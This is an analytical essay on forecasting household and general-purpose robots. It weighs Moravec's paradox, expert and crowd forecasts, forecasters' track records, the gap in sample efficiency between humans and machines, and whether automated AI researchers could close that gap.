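Moravec is better known for the paradox mentioned earlier. Computers could easily manage checkers and intelligence tests, but it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He thought this was because abstract thought is much newer than perception and movement, perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

Erdil thinks a skill's age alone is an inadequate explanation, because basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. His version requires a skill to be old and to have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because being good at it brings little advantage when everyone around you is bad at it.

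He adds a condition about data. Machines should master a skill earlier if evolution has done little to optimise it in people, and if they can train on much more of it than anyone sees in a lifetime. So he expects these kinds of work to go first:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science
- software engineering
- writing, composing and digital art
- much of what senior managers do remotely

The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should take longer to automate. Erdil separates jobs by the dexterity they require, so he doesn't put teachers and pharmacists in that group even though they usually work in person.

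Erdil's most original suggestion is a way to estimate how much evolution has optimised a skill. Strong selection should leave people with similar abilities. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as somebody else's, but one mathematician might be ten times as productive as another. People tend to call a skill hard when the best are far ahead of the rest, which is why chess looks harder than walking. Erdil proposes that the further the best people are ahead of the median person after equal training, the earlier machines are likely to take over the task.

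Erdil calls this one signal among many, and it has obvious problems. Nearly every adult can tie a shoelace, so success rates barely vary, but speed or neatness might vary a lot. In table tennis, the best players are far better than the median person, which suggests early automation, but the game depends on fast perception and movement, which suggests late automation. Erdil also concedes that if evolution found the best design quickly, a skill's age would be little help in predicting when it will be automated.

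Events since Erdil wrote in December 2024 broadly fit his account. METR's time horizons have doubled much faster in software than in driving. But developers could train models for software on the internet's code, and they had no comparable collection of data on hand movements. Erdil's account includes both evolution and data, so this fit can't show that the evolutionary part contributes to its predictions.

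### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Critics of the paradox say that nobody has tested it properly. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. Researchers have instead concentrated on tasks they find interesting, ignoring those that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright a picture is, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting next year's hit songs.

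This alone could produce the paradox. Imagine 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard for people and machines. Difficulty for people then has no relation to difficulty for machines. Suppose researchers mention every task that is easy for one and hard for the other, but only a tenth of the rest. Of the 220 tasks they mention, 200 fit the paradox, and the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is −0.82.

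The critics also doubt that abstract reasoning is a separate, easy skill. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed settings with complete rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed outside them. Reasoning about ordinary life needs common sense, which was supposed to be hard. If reasoning depends on abilities that animal brains already had, we can infer little about how hard it is to build from how recently it appeared.

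Their other objection is that the paradox has a poor record as a forecast. Recognising objects in photographs used to be a standard example of what machines couldn't do. Around 2012, deep learning made machines much better at it, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. Anyone relying on the paradox would have had no warning, and might be just as unprepared for a breakthrough in robot hands.

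Given these criticisms, the paradox isn't an established law, but it could still be true. Selecting interesting tasks could have created the pattern or exaggerated a real one. People forecasting robots also have less need for a sample of all possible tasks, because they are concerned with the jobs people would pay a robot to do, and few of those are as easy as measuring brightness.

Erdil and his critics could settle much of this by ranking a few dozen paid tasks by evolutionary age and by how much people vary in how well they do them, then comparing those rankings with the dates when machines took over each task. A rival ranking based only on the amount of available data would show whether evolution adds anything to the prediction. Until somebody does this, the evolutionary argument is a reasonable hint about the order of automation but gives no dates.

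### Asking a panel of experts

The most systematic survey of expert opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents its first results, from 339 experts. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a median.

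LEAP has run a wave of questions on robotics, but its most quoted date is for artificial general intelligence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The definition requires an AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

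Household robots do appear in a LEAP question about AI at the end of 2030. The panel chose between scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, though they work more slowly than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional help.

The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match. The average expert said 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute for first presenting these figures as probabilities. Someone who is 95% sure that slow progress will win 60% of the votes should answer 60%, and so should someone who is only 55% sure of it. The answers are expected vote shares, which can't be turned into probabilities without more information.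 The institute accepted this and corrected its wording.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario would also cover a world with less progress than it describes. That is a fair defence of the question, but it makes the answers useless for forecasting dishwasher robots, because the panel could still choose the slow scenario if no robot can load a dishwasher in 2030.

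Other expert forecasts have similar problems with definitions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also cites a panel from 2020 and 2021 that expected machines to automate 47% of the time spent washing dishes within ten years. It isn't clear what that would look like, or whether an ordinary dishwasher counts. Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas thinks a general-purpose humanoid for chores needs about another decade of progress in both hardware and AI.

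The reasons people give for their forecasts are often more useful than their numbers. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster with a strong past record explains why he expects driverless cars to have less than 7% of the ride-hailing market by 2027. He argues that the technology develops faster than it can be deployed, because companies have to satisfy regulators city by city. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the pace of robot progress depends largely on the supply of high-quality training data. Forecasters can check both regulatory approvals and the supply of data along the way.

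### Dates from the crowd

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has several questions about robots. One of them, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, concerns a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. The forecast rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026.

The reasons listed for a high forecast include cheap Chinese humanoids, progress in learning from video, and robots already on sale for less than $20,000. Another is uncertainty about the resolution criteria, which may mean that some forecasters expect a generous ruling on what counts. The main reason for a lower forecast is that complex tasks still require teleoperation. The question specifies a price and a way of learning, but no success rate.

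Metaculus (2024) covers harder targets, including a robot that can change a nappy. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers only household work before 2031. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* requires the robot to build the computer on its own, which would include handling cables, a task Rivière and Denain found robots couldn't yet manage.

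| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that learns from video, under $20,000, before 2030 | 74% | 112 | July 2026 |
| Building a personal computer unaided | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| Matching a kindergartner at LEGO | March 2027 (April 2025 to January 2030) | 219 | October 2025 |
| Reliable, general household robot | August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038) | 53 | October 2025 |
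| Changing a nappy | July 2041 | Not given | October 2025 |
| Household humanoids sold before 2031 | 3.47 million | 23 | October 2025 |

The top and fourth rows may look inconsistent, but a robot can learn from video and still be unreliable, like Skild AI's S1.

Groups of forecasters also disagree on nearly the same question. In December 2025, the prediction market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave a 49% chance of such a robot before 2030. The market counts a robot developed anywhere in the world, even if it isn't for sale. If Metaculus's range for its household robot covers the middle half of the forecast, as its ranges usually do, the corresponding chance is about 30%. The two groups may have read "reliable" differently, and with 53 forecasters on Metaculus, a few confident people can move the result.

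Forecasts for later decades are even harder to test because the wait for an outcome is so long. Fortune (2026) reports Bank of America's projection of 3 billion humanoids by 2060. Reaching that number from 3.47 million at the end of 2030 would take growth of about 25% a year for thirty years, ignoring robots that wear out.

### Who has been right about robots

Brooks has one of the longest public records. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions, mostly of the form "no earlier than" a given year, and he has graded them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says they held up pretty well, though he was a little too optimistic overall.

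Outside driving, only two of his robot predictions had reached their date. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside the front door before 2025, or a robot finding its way around almost any American home, including steps and clutter, before 2026. By his account, nobody had done either, so both predictions were correct. But a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so much later dates would have been just as correct so far.

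Brooks's predictions about driving show that whether a forecast counts as right can depend on who judges it. He said no major city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that Waymo had a service that looked and felt like this in San Francisco by the start of 2025, but he doesn't count it as a clear miss because remote staff help the cars. A passenger would probably say he was wrong by about seven years.

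It will be harder to grade his newest prediction, that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. A slow machine with two simple grippers might satisfy both this prediction and the Metaculus date of 2032 for a household robot, though the two seem to conflict.

Company promises have done much worse. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he finds that none had come true, even late. These eighteen aren't independent draws from all such promises, because Brooks chose the list and the executives shared the same mistaken belief about how hard driving was. If they were, the true success rate would probably be below 15%, but they may be closer to one piece of evidence than eighteen.

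In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's robotaxi fleet in Austin would grow to 500 cars that year. By November the plan was to double the fleet, from about 30 cars to 60. Musk also wanted to open in six more cities by the end of the year, but Tesla opened in none, though Dallas followed in 2026. Waymo, by contrast, kept its promise to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025. It was expanding a service that already worked.

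One humanoid company's chief executive has said its robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030. That is about 13 million homes, nearly four times Metaculus's forecast for worldwide sales of household humanoids by then. Other founders are more cautious. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

Professional forecasters have a better general record, but almost none of it concerns robots. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades forecasts on 38 questions from 2022 and finds that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, did about as well as experts in each subject. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups underestimated AI models' progress on three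 tests covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. None of those tests involved physical movement, so the results don't show that either group underestimates progress in robotics.

In one of the few forecasts about humanoids that have been resolved, the yearly State of AI Report predicted that investment would tail off as companies struggled to find customers. The report's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* says the forecast was right about the product but wrong about investment, which rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025.

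| Forecaster | Resolved cases about robots or driverless cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executives on self-driving cars, 2017 list | 18 | None came true |
| Tesla's targets for 2025 | 7 (one fleet size, six cities) | None met on time |
| Waymo's new cities for 2025 | 2 | Both met |
| Brooks on household and delivery robots | 2 | Both correct, in a forgiving format |
| State of AI Report on humanoids | 1 | Wrong about investment |
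| Forecasting tournament of 2022 | None identified among 38 questions | No evidence either way |

These numbers are a good reason to distrust a company that promises a new ability by a certain year, but the samples are far too small to show that anyone can predict robots well. If a forecaster gave many robot questions a 74% chance and the events happened half the time, we would need about 25 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting the error, and more if the questions all depended on the same breakthrough.

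## Whether a robot forecast needs the gap explained

Robot forecasters' track records are too short for anyone to tell which forecasters to trust. How much an explanation of the gap between human and machine learning would help depends on what they are forecasting.

### The argument that forecasters need an explanation

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls robotics "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem". Since people quickly learn to operate existing robots, he expects that a machine that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Without one, developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. With a claim about dates added, his view becomes an argument in four steps:

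1. A general-purpose robot has to handle tasks and places that were absent from its training.
2. Developers can't collect data for every task in every place.
3. So the robot needs much better sample efficiency than robots have now.
4. Nobody can say when sample efficiency will improve that much without knowing what causes the gap.

If all of this is right, any date for general-purpose robots is a guess.

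Some robots need to handle new tasks much more than others do. Amazon's Vulcan arm does commercial work in a warehouse arranged to suit it, and it doesn't have to do unrelated tasks such as making a bed. Even at home, most of the work is a short list of chores that repeat every week. A robot that did the twenty most common chores would encounter new plates and new kitchens but few new tasks. By contrast, the Metaculus question about a robot that learns from video includes new tasks in its definition.

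The claim about collecting data is a claim about cost. Robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, as Fortune (2026) notes, so developers have to pay for recordings. Most of Physical Intelligence's household tasks took under nine hours of data each. At nine hours each, 10,000 tasks would take 90,000 hours, or $1.8 million of labour at $20 an hour. But if each step towards more varied conditions takes ten times as much data, as Holson suspects, three steps would raise the cost to $1.8 billion and five would raise it to $180 billion. A large company could afford $1.8 billion, but probably not $180 billion.

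For some work, lack of data is a problem as well as cost. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that people have left plenty of advice about most tasks but no record of the steps involved in doing them. He compares learning from this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even a far more efficient learner can't learn from examples that don't exist. This is a smaller obstacle for household chores than for work that few people do or that employers keep private, since anyone can film themselves washing up.

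The conclusion that robots need better sample efficiency could mean that they need less data for each new task, or less data in total, counting pretraining. GEN-1.5 needs little data for a new task, but its pretraining lasted nearly five times as long as an 18-year-old has been awake. Customers would care only about how quickly a robot learned their chores, so a company could sell one that learned them quickly without having closed the gap in total data.

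Researchers can measure each year how much data a robot needs for a new task, and extend the trend without knowing why it is falling. If progress depends on a discovery, they have no trend to extend. An explanation would then be more useful, but it still wouldn't supply a date. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how fusion powers the Sun, but nobody could predict from that when a fusion power station would open. Forecasters who knew the brain's learning rule would likewise know what engineers have to build, but not how long building it would take.

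### The argument that they can do without one

Measured trends already reflect how inefficiently machines learn. Dyna's scores came from models with all the weaknesses of current learning methods, so a curve through those scores estimates how far such methods get with more data, whatever causes those weaknesses. Some roboticists forecast this way. Sergey Levine gave a date of 2030 in a 2025 interview that Patel introduces as a discussion of scaling up the data and hardware for a "full-blown robotics explosion".

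Inefficient training can also be affordable, because one training run serves every copy of a robot. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public project on the code-sharing site GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train that person, who could then work on only one project at a time. A model that needs the same training can still be profitable because millions of users share the cost.

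For a robot, the cost of training data works out as

cost per robot = S/N + L

S is the cost of the data that all the robots share, N is the number of robots sold, and L is the cost of teaching each robot the specifics of its own home. The straight line through Dyna's scores reached 90% at about 1.3 billion hours, which would cost $26 billion at $20 an hour. That is $260,000 per robot if spread over 100,000 robots, or about $7,500 if spread over the 3.47 million household humanoids that Metaculus forecasters expect by the end of 2030. A company that can sell millions of robots therefore has an advantage, but the robots have to work well before anyone will buy that many.

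Selling more robots does not reduce L. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, that it isn't worth building a new training process for every small part of every job, and that people are valuable because they don't need one.

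Homes differ from one another, as laboratories do. Suppose that 100 chores depend on details of the home, such as where the pans go and how the old dishwasher latches. If each chore took nine hours of demonstrations, L would be $18,000, almost the price of a $20,000 robot. If each took five minutes, as GEN-1.5's simple tasks did, L would be about $170. So although sharing the cost of pretraining among copies makes inefficient pretraining affordable, a household robot still has to learn quickly once it arrives.

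### Birds and planes

Engineers have often built machines without understanding the natural version. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines people before the first aeroplane objecting that nobody knew how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing. The objections would have been accurate, but they wouldn't have helped predict when people would fly. A better method was to compare the power per kilogram of engines with that of bird muscle. In Kokotajlo's data, engines improved for years, and powered flight arrived at about the time they caught up with muscle.

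He concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. For AI, he thinks the quantities to watch are probably network size and training length, compared with a human brain and a human lifetime.

His reasoning starts from how evolution works. It tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would be good enough for an engineer. The effect on a forecast follows from the rule for updating odds:

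new odds that the machine is easy to build = old odds × P(efficient brain if easy) / P(efficient brain if hard)

If people would have efficient brains in either case, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the odds barely change. The brain's sample efficiency would then be almost no evidence about how hard it is to build a capable machine.

Kokotajlo claims that extra power makes a working design easier to find, not that it can rescue any design. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine 100 times as powerful. He also says that a good argument from sample efficiency would have to show that machines can't do the job without it, and that engineers won't work out how to achieve it soon after networks reach the necessary size and training time. He sketched an argument of this kind and thought it was good, but he wasn't convinced, because somebody in 1895 could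 have said equally plausible things about steering an aeroplane.

Critics reply that the important quantity is obvious only afterwards. Fusion experiments have long matched the temperature of the Sun's core, but no fusion power station exists, partly because hot plasma is so hard to control. A forecaster who had watched only the temperature would have wrongly predicted fusion power stations. Kokotajlo also chose flight as his example before checking other inventions. He calls it weak evidence and asks for a wider survey.

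The history of flight partly supports both sides. According to Google Arts & Culture, Samuel Langley's aircraft had an engine with the best power-to-weight ratio in the world until 1906. Langley's last attempt to fly it failed on 8 December 1903, and the Wright brothers flew nine days later with an engine that must have been worse by that measure. In 1914, pilots fitted Langley's aircraft with an 80-horsepower engine and could still hardly turn it, while the Wrights had flown circles in 1904 with 18 horsepower. Power wasn't enough without control. But someone solved control while engines were reaching the necessary power, as Kokotajlo's argument predicts.

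Brooks uses the same analogy to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In his version, early AI research is like flying in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning is a good enough engine that arrived only about a decade ago. He uses this to explain his unease about predictions of human-level intelligence within two, three or even seven decades. He admits that he held this belief before he found the analogy. Since the analogy fits both forecasts, we can't use it to decide which is right.

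It is also unclear which quantity robot forecasters should watch. Computers have reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's calculations per second, and several companies have pretrained robot models on about as many hours of experience as a person is awake before adulthood, or more. Robots still learn less well than people, so neither quantity has been as useful a target as bird muscle was for engineers. Something else must matter, such as the quality of the experience, the size of the network or the way it learns.

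### When a trend would break

A forecaster extending a trend needs to know what is causing it. This is often easier to find out than why people need less data than machines, because developers know how much they spent on recordings and which parts of their method they changed.

In an invented example, a robot fails at 40% of its tasks in 2026, and its failure rate halves every year, reaching 10% in 2028. Getting from 10% to 1% takes 3.3 halvings, so the trend predicts 1% in 2031. But suppose half of the progress came from rapid growth in human video, and companies run out of affordable new video in 2028. The failure rate then halves only every two years and reaches 1% in about 2035. A forecaster could have avoided most of this error by tracking the supply of video, without a theory of human learning.

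The cause of the gap becomes relevant when developers can make further progress only by closing it. If they already have video of nearly every chore and robots still can't learn a new one from a few examples, more recordings won't help much, and the old trend is a poor guide to when a better method will arrive. The trend could also break upwards if somebody finds such a method early. Hardware limits would cause a third kind of break, in which test scores for each attempt keep rising but the robots wear out or work too slowly to sell.

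### What each explanation predicts

The proposed causes of the gap lead to different expectations about robots.

| If the main cause is | What robots should do | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experience | Improve greatly with more, and more varied, human video | With the method and network unchanged, broader video lets robots do unfamiliar chores after one or two demonstrations |
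| Size | Improve until onboard computers limit them | The same training works far better on new chores when a much larger network runs on a computer outside the robot |
| A missing algorithm | Improve slowly, then jump | A new method needs a hundredth of the data on many unrelated tasks, with the same network size, pretraining data and robot |
| The body | Improve as fast as hands, sensors and motors do | The same method and number of demonstrations work far better with soft, touch-sensitive hands |

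Each observation changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, which few published robot results do. Human video has helped in most of the studies described earlier, but this is only weak evidence that experience explains the gap, because relevant data would help almost any learner, including one that lacked an important algorithm. Stronger evidence would be a robot that learned new chores about as fast as a person after a lifetime's worth of varied experience.

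Smooth progress can produce a jump in performance, as in the example of the ten plugs, so a jump wouldn't prove that somebody had found a missing algorithm.

Gradual progress wouldn't rule out a missing algorithm either. Patel believes that current systems lack a human-like way of learning on the job, but he expects the solution to arrive gradually. He compares it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively and developers have improved ever since. He thinks some company will make a start, and its competitors will soon copy and improve on it. In December 2025, he thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

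The explanations can also be true at the same time. A larger network may learn things from human video that a smaller one can't, and better hands might let a robot learn more from the same demonstrations. A forecaster should therefore treat the explanations as a list of possible obstacles and ask which one will delay a particular robot the longest.

### A forecast with and without the cause

The following numbers are invented to show how much an explanation could help a forecaster. The forecaster estimates whether, at the end of 2035, companies will be selling a robot that can learn new household chores, and whether robots will be doing most of the picking in large new warehouses. The weights are the forecaster's probabilities that data, a missing algorithm or hardware is the main obstacle. Each remaining number is the chance of success if that obstacle is the main one.

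| Main obstacle | Weight | New household chores | Warehouse picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Algorithm | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Hardware | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Overall chance | | 0.37 | 0.93 |

The overall chance is the weighted average. For household chores it is

0.4 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.37

If the forecaster learned which obstacle was the main one, the household forecast would move to 60%, 25% or 15%. The warehouse forecast would stay between 90% and 95%.

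The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the numbers in the table are right, the expected score on the household question is 0.37 × 0.63, or 0.233. Knowing the main obstacle would lower it to 0.197, an improvement of about 16%. On the warehouse question the improvement would be about 0.5%.

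Knowing the cause matters much less for warehouse picking because robots already do that work and buyers can arrange the building around them. Even for household robots, 16% is a modest gain, given that it assumes somebody has settled the whole dispute. A 60% chance would still leave much of the uncertainty.

Errors in the other estimates could matter as much. Lowering the estimated chance of success if data is the main obstacle from 0.60 to 0.40 would reduce the household forecast from 37% to 29%. Shifting half of the probability that data is the main obstacle to the missing algorithm would reduce the forecast from 37% to 30%. A forecaster might learn as much from a good estimate of how fast video collection will grow as from better evidence about the brain.

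The calculation also assumes a single main obstacle. If a household robot needed better data, a better algorithm and better hands, and each had an independent 70% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all three in time would be about 34%.

### If automated researchers close the gap first

AI systems might find a way to learn from less data before anyone explains how people do it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this is likely if AI research becomes fully automated. In its scenario, AI systems rapidly improve AI software inside data centres and develop a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. Companies then use it to teach AI the jobs that people do outside data centres.

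A method developed on digital tasks might not work on physical ones, but Forethought replies that learning methods carry over to new subjects much better than trained networks do. The method behind AlphaZero can learn both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Engineers designed the transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control. Researchers could also develop a method on one set of digital tasks, test it on very different digital tasks and a few physical ones, and keep only what transfers.

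These examples are all famous successes, and some methods don't transfer to other domains. Transformers that Teney and colleagues tuned for mathematics did worse on language than the standard design. Even a method that transfers may not learn efficiently, since robots that use transformers still need far more data than people do.

Reed doubts that AI researchers confined to a data centre could tell which learning method was best without testing them on real problems. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known programming test. If graders make that many mistakes on code, they could easily make more on a robot loading a dishwasher, where simulators get contact and soft objects wrong. Forethought's few physical tests would help, but they would also limit the research to the speed of real robots.

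Patel finds the whole plan implausible because it requires automated researchers that lack a child's basic learning abilities to solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. Evolution is a partial counterexample, since it produced efficient learners without being an efficient learner itself. But it took hundreds of millions of years, so it shows only that an inefficient search can eventually succeed.

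Forethought itself expects inefficient learning to cause delays. Current models learned how the transformer works largely because people have written so much about it. A newly invented method would have no textbooks or example code, and AI researchers that need a lot of data to learn would struggle to master it until they had produced some. Forethought would still be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the rapid phase. It is less confident about the period before that phase, because a lack of data on research work could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

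There is little good evidence on how fast this would happen. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence, since earlier studies relied on flawed data and models. A forecast can still include the possibility. In the invented example above, if automated researchers have a 30% chance of finding the missing algorithm early enough to raise the chance of success from 25% to 60%, the chance of success in that row of the table becomes 35.5%, and the household forecast rises from 37% to 41%. The increase is small because a new algorithm doesn't help when data or hardware is the main obstacle.

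### What physical testing would still delay

Even an efficient learner would need examples. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, giving about 300 years of experience. At 160 working hours a month, that is 640,000 hours, which would cost about $13 million at $20 an hour. DYNA-2 was trained on more human video than that, a million hours, and scored 53% on its maker's tests. One job is a narrower target than Dyna's whole set of tasks, but the plan still depends on learning much more from each hour than current robots do.

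Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid phase. It takes seriously the risk that companies will refuse to share recordings of their work because rivals could benefit. It expects many to share them if the AI trained on their data works only for them, although teaching the AI would then take longer than if companies pooled their recordings.

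Inference Magazine is more sceptical about robots. An automated researcher can test an idea for a better language model entirely on a computer, but testing one for a better robot takes slow, expensive trials. Better simulators would reduce the number of trials but probably not eliminate them.

Running many trials at once removes some of the delay. By the earlier calculation, supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability takes about 100 hours of trials. Testing 1,000 policies that thoroughly would take 100,000 hours, but 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day could do it in five days.

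Wear tests are harder to speed up. At the pace assumed earlier, a million grasps take 139 days. If engineers needed five designs, each based on what went wrong with the last, the tests alone would take almost two years. They could make the hands grasp faster, but faster movement may wear out different parts.

Robots also need a broad range of hardware research. Inference Magazine describes British government-funded projects on electronic skin and artificial muscles, including one in which an electric current squeezes layers of liquid droplets. Small electric motors waste much of their power as heat, a particular problem in fingers. AI could suggest materials and layouts, but somebody would still have to make them and test whether they survive a month of hard use.

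One reader of the magazine objected that very capable AI wouldn't have to wait for better robots, since it should learn to operate existing ones at least as well as people do. The objection is strong for slow, light chores but much weaker for jobs that need durable fingers or human speed.

Another reader pointed out that there would be too few robots at first, and that people would have to build factories to make more. If a better learning method arrived suddenly, the robots already in use might improve within weeks, but the number of homes with a robot would still depend on how fast factories could build them.
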